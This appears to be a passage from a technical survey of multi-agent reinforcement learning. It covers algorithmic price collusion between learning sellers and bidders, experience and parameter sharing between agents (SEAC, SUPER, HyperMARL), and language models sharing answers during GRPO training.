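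In one run, two chosen-price learners settled on a price of 8.89, and each earned about 3.45 per round. Either seller could have earned about 6.79 by charging one step less, but neither learned this. Each seller's estimate for the lower price came from earlier rounds, mostly ones in which the other seller charged even less, and the estimate stopped changing once the seller stopped charging that price.

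Asker and colleagues prove that two counterfactual learners of this kind can settle only at an equilibrium of the one-round game. At any other pair of prices, at least one seller would earn more at a different price, and its estimate for that price eventually overtakes the others. Chosen-price learners can settle at any price on the grid, depending on their starting estimates.

### More sellers, more experiments and more foresight

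The table gives the median final price in several versions of the market. The first three rows come from a larger set of 1,000 runs each. In the last three, the sellers remember the previous round's prices and use a discount factor of 0.95.

| Setting | Counterfactual learners | Chosen-price learners |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.13 | 8.39 |
| Three sellers | 2.13 | 2.84 |
| Five sellers | 2.03 | 2.03 |
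| Two sellers with memory and foresight | 6.25 | 10.00 |
| The same, with random experiments | 4.59 | 9.58 |
| Three sellers with memory and foresight | 3.34 | 9.17 |

When five sellers used algorithms that learned only from the prices they chose, prices ended above the competitive level in only 12% of runs. The low share depends on the cheapest seller taking the whole market. When the products differed and buyers did not all go to the cheapest seller, prices with five sellers ended above the competitive level in 67% of runs.

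Random experiments lowered prices less than one might expect. In the version without memory that had the most experimentation, two learners that updated only the price they chose picked a random price at least 40% of the time for 10,000 rounds. The median price fell to 4.15, but some runs still ended at 10.

Asker and colleagues found that a simpler remedy worked better. They programmed the chosen-price learner to assume only that demand does not rise as its price goes up. If the learner charges 6 and sells nothing, it can also lower its estimates for all prices above 6. If it sells half a unit at 6, a price of 5 would have earned at least 1.5, so it raises its estimate for 5 to 1.5 if that estimate is lower. The learner needs neither the other seller's price nor a model of demand. Final prices in the market without memory ranged from 2.03 to 3.84, and learning was at least ten times faster.

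Counterfactual updates also lowered prices in the versions with memory and foresight, but did not restore competition. As with tit for tat, the calculation leaves out the other seller's later reaction. To account for that reaction, the learner has to rely on its estimates for the situation after a price cut, and if neither seller ever cuts its price, those estimates are never tested against real data.

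The threat of punishment may therefore support some of these high prices. It cannot explain most of the markup among chosen-price learners, because their median was already 8.75 when they had memory but put no weight on future profit.

### How stale estimates bring back the high price

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how learners that keep experimenting can still return to high prices repeatedly, through a mechanism the paper calls spontaneous coupling. In its simplest pricing example, two sellers with no costs each charge 0.5 or 2, and demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Each seller earns more at the low price whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

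Suppose that sellers A and B are chosen-price learners with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future profit. Both have charged 2 for a long time and value it at 1. Now and then each has tried 0.5 and earned 1.25, which has raised A's estimate for the low price to 1.01 and B's to 0.98. If neither experiments for a while, the next rounds go as follows:

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates for 0.5 and 2 afterwards | B's estimates for 0.5 and 2 afterwards |
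|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.03, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.91 |

While both charge 0.5, their estimates for 0.5 fall in every round. Their estimates for 2 stay close to what that price earned when both charged it. In round 3, A alone returns to 2, sells nothing and cuts its price again. In round 7 both return to 2 and earn 1 each, and each further round at that price confirms the choice. The cycle starts again once enough experiments have left 0.5 with the higher estimate.

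Counterfactual learners would abandon the high price permanently. Whenever both charge 0.5, each calculates that charging 2 would have earned nothing. The estimate for 2 therefore falls towards 0, while the estimate for 0.5 never falls below 0.625.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this result for a continuous-time approximation, in which learners make many very small updates. If one action is strictly best whatever the others do, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate will learn that action, whichever algorithms its peers use. Counterfactual updates make the rates equal. In games without such an action, learners with equal rates and little exploration end up with actions that survive the repeated removal of any action that is always worse than another. In the market of Asker and colleagues, only the prices 2.03 and 2.13 survive. The theorem covers learners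 with a single estimate per action, so it doesn't conflict with the higher prices that counterfactual learners with memory reached.

More exploration also makes the rates more equal, but a lot of it is needed. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's games, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a pool that grows by 80% and is then split equally. Each player is always better off keeping the money. If both start with the same estimates, they can keep returning to cooperation unless they act at random in at least two thirds of rounds. Researchers usually set the share of random rounds at 10% or less.

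Two learners' actions are most strongly coupled when both run the same program. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that two learners using the same deterministic algorithm always end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once their histories match, they make the same choice in every later round, so neither sees again what it would earn by defecting alone. Learners that keep choosing partly at random learn to defect if their play converges.

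### Auctions that reveal the winning bid

An auctioneer can give bidders the information they need to update on bids they didn't make. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning bidders who both valued an item at 1 and could bid in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. After a million auctions, the average bid across 1,000 experiments was 0.24.

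In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, bids reached the competitive level. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to what the winner does once the two bids are no longer equal. In a first-price auction, the winner gains by lowering its bid until it is just above the other's, which helps the two bidders return to the same low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

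First-price bids also became competitive when the auctioneer told both bidders the lowest bid that would have won, which let them update their estimates for every bid. Suppose both bid 0.3 until one moves to 0.4 and the other follows. If they update only the estimate for the bid they make, their estimates for 0.3 remain high from when both bid it, and they soon return to 0.3. Updating every estimate prevents this, because 0.3 would have lost to 0.4 and its estimate falls sharply. Google began to give bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

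*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the low bids in first-price auctions between algorithms depend on the bidders' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high. It also finds that bids were significantly higher when a Q-learner faced EXP3 instead of a copy of itself.

Algorithms can also learn to collude in second-price auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Two of the keywords were the advertisers' own brand names, and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three was always best for the individual advertiser, but in 18 of 50 runs both learned not to bid on the other's brand name. This doubled their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

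### When high prices last

If the sellers stop experimenting, a high price can become permanent. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, study chosen-price learners that remember the last round's prices, experiment until a deadline, and from then on always charge the price with the highest estimate. They prove that a high price locks in if two conditions hold at the deadline:

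1. The high price has the highest estimate, both in the situation the sellers are then in and in the situation where all of them have just charged it.
2. When all have just charged the high price, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever.

Both conditions can hold even when undercutting is profitable, provided the sellers have not learned this by the deadline. They will not learn it afterwards.

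Chica and colleagues also prove that lock-in has a positive probability even if all estimates start at zero. Their lower bound covers only the case in which every seller happens to draw the high price in every experimental round. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most about 1 in 50,000, which is too small to indicate how often lock-in happens. The same argument applies to the competitive price if that price yields some profit, so luck during the experiments can determine which price the market ends up with.

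Prices also depend on whether sellers update at the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had each seller change its price at random moments and varied how often both did so at once. Chosen-price learners without memory reached high prices when they always updated at the same time and nearly competitive prices when they updated at independent times. In one experiment with two prices, the sellers updated at the same time for 100,000 updates and then at independent times. After the switch, the cycles stopped and both sellers charged the low price most of the time. A seller that returns to the high price alone, like A in round 3, finds the other still charging the low one.

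Learners with memory were less sensitive to timing if they could see each other's current price. High prices then survived even when the sellers moved independently. If they saw only the other's average price since their own last change, high prices mostly disappeared. Auctions force bidders to move at the same time, whereas shops usually change prices when they like. In Western Australia, however, the law requires petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day.

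The word "asynchronous" has several meanings in this literature. Asker and colleagues use it for a learner that updates only its estimate for the price it charged, and they find that this raises prices. Conjeaud and colleagues use it for sellers that change their prices at different times, which they find lowers prices. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, it describes any method that updates only some of its estimates at each step.

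### Collusion or failed learning

Researchers disagree about whether these high prices amount to collusion. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts this with Abada and colleagues' view that high prices harm consumers whatever policy or learning algorithm produced them.

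By Harrington's definition, sellers without memory cannot collude. Some economists call their high prices spurious collusion, meaning that the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that spontaneous coupling is still a form of collusion, because its outcomes look exactly like those of a market in which sellers enforce high prices through punishment.

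Sellers with memory are a harder case. In a 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price. The other seller cut its price in response, and then both returned to the high price, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites a proof that policies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern. A systematic test would have to check every possible deviation by a single seller. Researchers have done this when sellers choose between two prices, but with fifteen prices there are too many cases to check.

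Asker and colleagues offer a simpler check. They took policies from separate training runs in a similar market, paired them at random and switched off learning. The average price fell from 9.08 to about 4.7 among chosen-price learners, and from 3.91 to about 3.1 among counterfactual learners. Much of the high price among chosen-price learners seems to depend on the particular partner they trained with. If their policies punished price cuts by any seller, the price should have fallen less.

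It is also unclear how often real sellers learn in this way. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies that offer repricing software said their algorithms were self-learning. The learners of Calvano and colleagues needed about a million time steps, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). At one price change per hour, that would take more than 110 years, so a real seller would have to train in a simulator or use a faster method. Profit margins rose when German petrol stations adopted pricing software, but only in areas with more than one station. Chica and colleagues point out that the researchers behind this finding could not observe what the algorithms had learned.

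### Good for sellers, bad for buyers

Whether the chosen-price learners have good policies depends on whose interests count. In the basic market of Asker and colleagues, buyers take one unit at any price up to 10, so the price only determines how buyers and sellers split a fixed gain of 8. At a price of 2.13, buyers keep 7.87 and the sellers share 0.13, while at 8.34, buyers keep 1.66 and the sellers share 6.34. An engineer who compared the two kinds of learner by their returns against a copy of themselves would pick the chosen-price learner, even though it misses a profitable price cut in every round.

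Sellers have little reason to correct this failure. Asker and colleagues calculate that if either seller uses counterfactual updates, both end up at 2.13. A seller that adopts them therefore never gains, and it loses a great deal if the other seller is a chosen-price learner. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) let the owners choose how much their memoryless algorithms explore. In every equilibrium, both owners earned more than they would have under competition. In simulations, they tended to choose more exploration than would maximize their joint profit, because an algorithm that explores more can exploit one that explores less. This extra exploration reduced the collusion but did not end it. Buyers, regulators, or an auctioneer that earns more when bids are high are more likely than sellers to push for counterfactual updates.

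## Training on other agents' recorded experience

An agent can learn about an action it has not taken, without a simulator or a model, if a peer has already taken it. The peer's log records what actually happened, including how other agents responded. But those agents were responding to the peer, not the learner, and the logged actions came from a different policy than the learner's.

An engineer who uses experience sharing must therefore decide which records to share, how many, with whom, and how to correct for their coming from another agent. These choices were easy with Tan's hunters, because each used Q-learning and had only one partner. Policy-gradient methods need the correction, and larger groups can produce more records than a learner can use.

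### Shared Experience Actor-Critic

An actor-critic method trains two networks for each agent, a policy and a critic that estimates values. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave every agent its own pair of networks and trained both on the records of the whole group. At each step, agent $i$ adjusts its policy to reduce this loss:

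$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\hat{A}_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} w_k\, \hat{A}_k \log \pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)$$

$$\hat{A}_k = r_k + \gamma V_i(h'_k) - V_i(h_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid h_k)}$$

The term before the sum is the ordinary policy-gradient loss on the agent's own record. The sum applies the same rule to what each peer $k$ observed, did and received. The reward $r_k$ comes from the peer, but the values come from the learner's own critic $V_i$, so the advantage $\hat{A}_k$ measures how much better the peer's action turned out than that critic predicted. The importance weight $w_k$ corrects for the peer's different policy. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much peers' records count overall. Christianos and colleagues set it to 1 and found similar results over a wide range of settings. With $\lambda = 0$, each agent learns only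 from its own record.

The critic has a matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \big(V_i(h_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} w_k \big(V_i(h_k) - y_k\big)^2, \qquad y_k = r_k + \gamma V_i(h'_k)$$

This update moves each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The learner's critic can therefore estimate the value of situations that only its peers have visited.

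If robot A delivers a parcel while B's critic still values every situation at 0, the advantage of A's last move in B's update is 1. If B would have made that move with probability 0.1 and A made it with probability 0.8, the weight is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the record counts an eighth as much as one of B's own. By contrast, the move in the earlier example, which B makes half the time and A makes once in twenty tries, has a weight of 10.

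On average, the weights make each of A's moves count in proportion to how often B would make it. A move that A makes 80% of the time and that has a weight of 0.125 contributes 0.1, which is B's probability of making it. A move that A makes 5% of the time and that has a weight of 10 contributes 0.5, which is again B's probability. A hundred visits by A to a junction are therefore about as useful to B as a hundred visits of its own. A's log is most useful where it covers places that B has hardly visited.

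In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 because agents that train on the same records remain similar, although different random starting networks keep them from becoming identical. In the reviews published by the NeurIPS conference, one reviewer had expected the weights to shrink quickly towards zero as policies diverged, leaving peers' records with almost no effect. The reviewer accepted the explanation but pointed out that the method can then produce only similar policies.

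### What the weight leaves uncorrected

The weight corrects for a single choice by the peer, but not for the earlier choices that led to it. Suppose A turns left at the junction in every run and B does so in one run out of ten. A's records from the far end of the left aisle still enter B's training as often as A goes there. A full correction would also multiply by the weights of all A's earlier moves, leaving these records with almost no influence on B's training. Omitting that correction keeps the most useful records, but B's networks then have to fit many situations that B seldom meets.

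The formula also has no weights for the peer's later moves. This matters because Christianos and colleagues used five-step returns in their experiments, and these returns depend on everything A did during those steps.

Nor does the weight correct for company. When A drove the route, its companion was B, which was wandering around the dead end. When B drives the same route, its companion is A, which may be coming the other way with a parcel. The derivation avoids this problem through two assumptions:

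1. *Symmetry.* If two agents swap places, the environment treats each exactly as it treated the other.
2. *Reward independence.* From an agent's point of view, rewards depend only on its own action, and peers are part of the environment.

The second assumption is doubtful in some of the tasks Christianos and colleagues used to test the method. In one, predators earn a reward only if at least two of them reach the prey, so a recorded capture depends on what the partner did. The error is probably small while all agents behave alike, because the learner's future partners then act much like those in the log.

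### Results with rare rewards

Christianos and colleagues compared three ways of training agents on ten tasks with rare rewards. Independent agents learned from their own records, agents with shared experience used the losses above, and agents in the third group all used a single policy network. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

Sharing experience cut the number of training steps by up to 70%. On the hardest warehouse task, final returns were about 70% higher than with independent learning and about 160% higher than with a single policy. The table shows the scores of the best saved networks on four tasks.

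| Task and measure | Independent | One policy for all | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, one prey (return) | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging on a 15×15 grid (share of food collected) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Four robots, 10×11 warehouse (deliveries) | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Four robots, 10×20 warehouse (deliveries) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

Sharing experience helped more when rewards were rarer. In the easiest foraging task, the three methods did about equally well. Even with shared experience, agents did not learn to solve every task. In a battle from the video game StarCraft, the agents that shared experience had the highest average score of the three methods, but they had learned to run away from the enemy rather than defeat it.

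Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing also helps by keeping the agents at a similar level. This could explain the higher final returns, which faster discovery alone does not. When robots learn independently, the first one to learn how to deliver fills all the requests, so the others rarely receive a reward to learn from. One conference reviewer called the evidence for this explanation circumstantial. Another thought the competing algorithms were too weak, partly because they did not take advantage of the agents being interchangeable.

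Training with the method took only 0.4% to 3.9% longer than independent learning, because simulating the environment took up most of the time.

### Sharing only the surprising records

Q-learners can add a peer's recorded experience directly to their replay buffers. When Christianos and colleagues tried this, the benefit was smaller than for actor-critic agents. Sharing raised returns significantly in a foraging task, but in a warehouse task it only reduced the variation between runs.

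In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024) suspected that the agents had shared too much. In their method, SUPER, each agent shares only its surprising records, where surprise is the distance $\delta = |u - Q(h,a)|$ between the Q-learning target $u$ and the agent's current estimate $Q(h,a)$.

The agents repeat three steps:

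1. Each agent acts and adds its new records to its own replay buffer.
2. Each agent copies the records with the largest $\delta$ into the buffers of all its peers.
3. Each agent trains on a sample from its own buffer.

The best-performing version has a sharing target of 10%, so an agent shares a record if the record's $\delta$ is among the largest 10% of the last 1,500. The method therefore needs little communication bandwidth. It also doesn't need a central computer to train the agents.

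The main test was Pursuit, a game in which eight pursuers hunt 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16×16 grid. At least two pursuers must surround an evader to catch it. After 800,000 steps, the group's average return was 181.4 without sharing and 454.5 with it. The standard deviations were 4.1 and 5.9, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap. SUPER also helped in a battle between two teams, where the sharing team's return rose from −19.0 to 5.5 midway through training.

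Agents in Pursuit performed best when they shared between 1% and 10% of their records. Agents that shared everything did slightly worse than agents that shared nothing. One possible reason is that peers' records crowd an agent's own records out of its buffer. With eight pursuers, sharing 10% gives each agent 0.7 peer records for every record of its own, while sharing everything gives it seven. A buffer of 120,000 records then covers only the last 15,000 steps, compared with 120,000 steps when agents share nothing.

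Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because sharing a small random selection of records brought no significant gain either. Most records probably contain little that is new to a similar peer. Full sharing through one common buffer is still used, however. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to groups of three, five and ten agents that keep separate networks.

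### Two results for the same algorithm

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran Shared Experience Actor-Critic in Pursuit. At 800,000 steps it performed well below even the Q-learners that shared no experience, and it took around 8 million steps to catch up. This need not contradict the 2020 results, because the two papers made different comparisons.

Christianos and colleagues compared their method with the same actor-critic algorithm without sharing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared that method with Q-learners, which can train on each stored record many times, whereas the actor-critic agents use fresh records and then discard them. Their result shows that Q-learning is the better choice in Pursuit when training is limited to 800,000 steps. It does not show whether sharing helped or hurt the actor-critic agents, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues report no results for independent actor-critic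 agents in that game.

The rewards also differ. In Pursuit, agents receive a small penalty at every step and a small reward for standing next to an evader, so they get feedback long before their first capture. Christianos and colleagues found the largest gains where agents got no such feedback.

Poor tuning is a less likely cause, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues searched for better settings and found none that beat the defaults. However, the defaults came from other tasks, and most of the comparison algorithms did badly in both papers, which is a reason for caution about either ranking.

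### Choosing records for the receiver

The sender's surprise is only a rough guide to what the receiver needs, and Souza and colleagues found that sharing surprising records could harm learning. Their pole-balancing agents needed 460 episodes on average when they shared such records, compared with 300 for an agent learning alone, and 26 of 100 failed to master the task within 1,000 episodes. After every episode, an agent received up to 128 records, which entered its buffer with the highest priority for training. Souza and colleagues suspect that this constant stream kept agents from training on their older records. SUPER reduces this risk by limiting the share of records sent.

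In focused experience sharing, the method that halved the number of episodes, the receiving agent divides the range of each variable, such as the pole's angle, into bins. It counts its records for every combination of bins and action, then sends its partner a list of the combinations with ten or fewer records. The partner replies with a random selection of matching records.

Most of this gain came from the first partner. The median agent needed 254 episodes alone, 111 with one partner and 99 in a group of four. In a group of ten, the figure rose to 123. Souza and colleagues did not limit the total number of records an agent could receive, so crowding may have contributed here too. Each agent balanced its own pole, so it never had to deal with peers whose behaviour was changing.

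Counting records in bins is impractical when an agent observes camera images or hundreds of variables. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025) estimates uncertainty instead. A network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed random network for the records the agent has seen, and a large prediction error marks a record as unfamiliar. The estimate uses the whole record, including the action, the reward and the next situation.

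Castagna's agents choose one among themselves as the source at each exchange, rather than relying on a permanent teacher. The source can be the agent with the lowest average uncertainty or the one with the best recent results. The other agents then select records of its experience, for example those about which the source is much more certain than they are. In older teacher-student methods, an expert recommends actions to a novice, and this advice can hold the novice back once it has improved. Castagna tested the new method on pole balancing, a predator-prey game, simulated robot football and a ride-sharing simulation. It matched or beat competing transfer methods, with larger gains in the more complex environments.

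### Choosing whom to share with

Agents with the same hardware and goal can still need different policies if their surroundings differ. Garant, da Silva and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems*, using a network of 100 agents that either process incoming tasks or forward them to a neighbour. If all tasks arrive at the edge of the network, agents there have to pass them inwards and agents in the centre have to accept them, so a record from the edge would mislead an agent in the centre.

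The remedy was to group agents by their current conditions. Supervisor programs regularly collected each agent's records and summarised its surroundings, using its workload relative to its neighbours' and the rate at which those neighbours received tasks. They then shared records only between agents with similar summaries. This partly corrects for differences in the agents' neighbours, which importance weights don't correct for, because agents in the same group have neighbours in similar circumstances.

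Garant and colleagues measured the total extra time tasks took while the agents were still learning. With one supervisor for the whole network, sharing experience cut this time by nearly half. With nine supervisors, each responsible for about ten agents, it still fell by more than a quarter.

The grouping has to be meaningful, though. When Garant and colleagues added enough noise to the summaries to remove all their information, sharing was about as likely to halve the extra time as to double it. A single good result from ungrouped sharing may therefore be luck.

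### One network for all agents

In parameter sharing, all agents use the same network, so they don't need to exchange records. Each agent runs a copy on its own observations, and the records from all agents train the shared network. Policy-gradient learners then need no importance weights, because the same policy chose every action.

Parameter sharing works well when the agents are alike and the same observation calls for the same action. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies it to buses that learn how long to wait at stops. The buses share one network but behave differently because each acts on its own position and surroundings. Separate networks for each bus did worse, even with five times as much data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that parameter sharing clearly outperformed SUPER in a game where prey evade predators, but did much worse than SUPER in Pursuit, where the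 hunters have to approach an evader from different sides.

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) isolated the difference with two simple games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. The table gives average rewards for separate networks, a shared network, and a shared network that also receives each agent's ID.

| Game and number of agents | Separate networks | Common network | Common network with numbers |
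|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The value is 0.50 because two agents with the same network and the same observation each choose a given action with the same probability $p$. When there are two actions, they choose differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.50.

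Giving the network each agent's identification number helped only a little with this problem, even though the network can then learn a different response to each number. Tessera and colleagues found that the agents' updates conflicted. A change that made agent 1 more likely to go left did the same for agent 2. A network that received the number but no observation did better in the game of different actions. Leaving out observations is not a general solution, because most real tasks require them.

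Their solution, HyperMARL, trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of other networks. It receives a description $e_i$ of agent $i$ and outputs that agent's policy weights $\theta_i = h_\psi(e_i)$. The agent's policy then receives only its observation. To update the common parameters $\psi$, the method first averages the learning signal $Z_i$ over each agent's own records and then combines the results:

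$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \frac{\partial h_\psi(e_i)}{\partial \psi}\, Z_i$$

This separates each agent's identity from the noise in its observations. In a task where agents had to spread out, HyperMARL performed as well as separate networks, while ordinary parameter sharing struggled. In battles where the agents could all behave alike, it did about as well as parameter sharing. The main drawback that Tessera and colleagues acknowledge is that the hypernetwork has many parameters of its own.

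Whether shared or separate policies work better can also change during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found that a shared policy for two language-model roles performed slightly better early on, but separate policies later overtook it.

Parameter sharing may also affect whether agents cooperate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All agents shared one Q-network and one replay buffer. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

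Weng and Lee attribute the collapse mainly to the common network, whose internal representations of cooperative and defecting behaviour became hard to tell apart. The network is only part of the explanation, since defecting earns a higher reward in any single round and more exploration also led separate learners away from cooperation in the pricing experiments. The best evidence that the common network contributed is that cooperation survived more exploration when Weng and Lee split the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation also lasted longer when the network received information about the stage of training and the current amount of exploration.

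### When the agents are not alike

Shared Experience Actor-Critic and SUPER assume that all agents have the same possible observations and actions and that the environment responds to each in the same way. Engineers can sometimes restore this symmetry. In two-player Space Invaders, each player has a fixed colour, so one agent's screen images would confuse the other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a bar to the image to show which player the agent controlled, and had the agents swap players at random between episodes.

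Differences in ability do not prevent agents from learning from each other's records if the observations include those differences. In the foraging tasks of Christianos and colleagues, agents had different skill levels and could collect food only if their combined level was high enough. Every agent could see all the levels, so each record included the level of the agent that acted, and a weaker agent could learn from it without overestimating its own ability. If the levels had been hidden, the weaker agent would have learned to try for food it could not lift. An importance weight would not have helped, because it corrects for differences in the probability of an action, not in its result.

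When two agents have different goals, the sender's recorded rewards are wrong for the receiver. If A delivers to the north dock and B has to deliver to the south dock, training on A's log rewards B for going north. The movements in the log are still valid, so an engineer who knows B's reward rule can recalculate the rewards before B trains on them. What surprised A may also be irrelevant to B. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect the sender's surprise to work as a guide for choosing records when goals differ, and they suggest testing the receiver's surprise instead.

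Newer designs for mixed groups share only part of the network. *SHRED* (2026), a method for training simulated road users, gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists a common network for perception but separate networks for choosing actions and estimating values. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) gives a hypernetwork each robot's capabilities instead of an arbitrary identification number. The hypernetwork can then generate a policy for a robot with a new combination of capabilities, though the policy is not guaranteed to be good.

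Agents can also be at different stages of learning. Wu, Zeng and Mu (2025), in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, report that sharing records as Christianos and colleagues did would not suit such agents, because a novice's records could spoil a more advanced agent's learning. A similar problem arises when language models train on each other's answers. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) reports that weaker models' answers can set back stronger ones, and *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) limits the importance weights of mismatched answers.

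Wu and colleagues' agents exchange whole networks and recent scores instead of recorded experience. Three agents with different learning algorithms each play their own copy of an Atari game. An agent considers advice only from peers with higher scores, prefers the peer whose moves lead to the most promising situations, and follows that peer only if its network assigns the move a high enough probability. It can also replace its own network with a better one from a peer.

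Across 43 games, 96% of the 129 agents learned faster than they did alone, and 72% learned more than 100 times faster. These speedups partly reflect copying. A slow learner that adopts a fast learner's network immediately plays as well as the fast learner, even if its own algorithm has learned nothing. Copying is useful when every agent needs to perform well, but it works only if all agents have the same network design, observations and actions. The speedups are a much weaker measure of how quickly the group's best agent improves.

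## Language models that train on each other's answers

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes an answer. A checker program then gives a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. The policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and a rollout is one complete answer.

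Writing answers takes up much of the training time, so language models could save time by reusing each other's. This is easier than sharing records between robots in one respect, because each model works on its own copy of the problem and its peers can't interfere with it. But two language models can differ far more in what they would write than two robots that learned side by side differ in how they drive.

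### A group of eight answers

Much of this training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. GRPO needs no critic. The model writes a group of $K$ answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%.

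If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. (A group of eight correct answers teaches nothing either, but then there is less to learn.)

Adding one correct answer from a peer brings the group to nine answers with an average reward of 0.11. The peer's answer then has an advantage of +2.83 and each of the model's own answers has an advantage of −0.35, which gives the model a correct answer to imitate.

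The peer's answer comes from another policy, so it should carry an importance weight. That weight is useless when computed for a whole answer. If the learner gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the peer gave it, an answer of 700 tokens has a weight of $0.9^{700}$, or about $10^{-32}$. Researchers therefore weight each token separately or use the geometric mean of the token weights. Both methods keep the answer usable but only partly correct for the difference between the models.

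### Eight small models in a swarm

*Sharing is Caring*, published in September 2025 by the company Gensyn, tests a method called Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization, in which models exchange answers as plain text. Each model trains on its peers' answers without importance weights, as if it had written the answers itself.

The main experiment used eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A program generated problems in nine areas, such as arithmetic, logic and calendar puzzles, and checked the answers. In each of 2,000 rounds, every model trained on eight groups of eight answers. The experiment varied how many of the eight groups came from peers.

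| Own groups | Peers' groups | Total reward | Change from no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | +94% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | +68% |

These totals cover all models and rounds, so they reflect how fast the models learned as well as how good they became.

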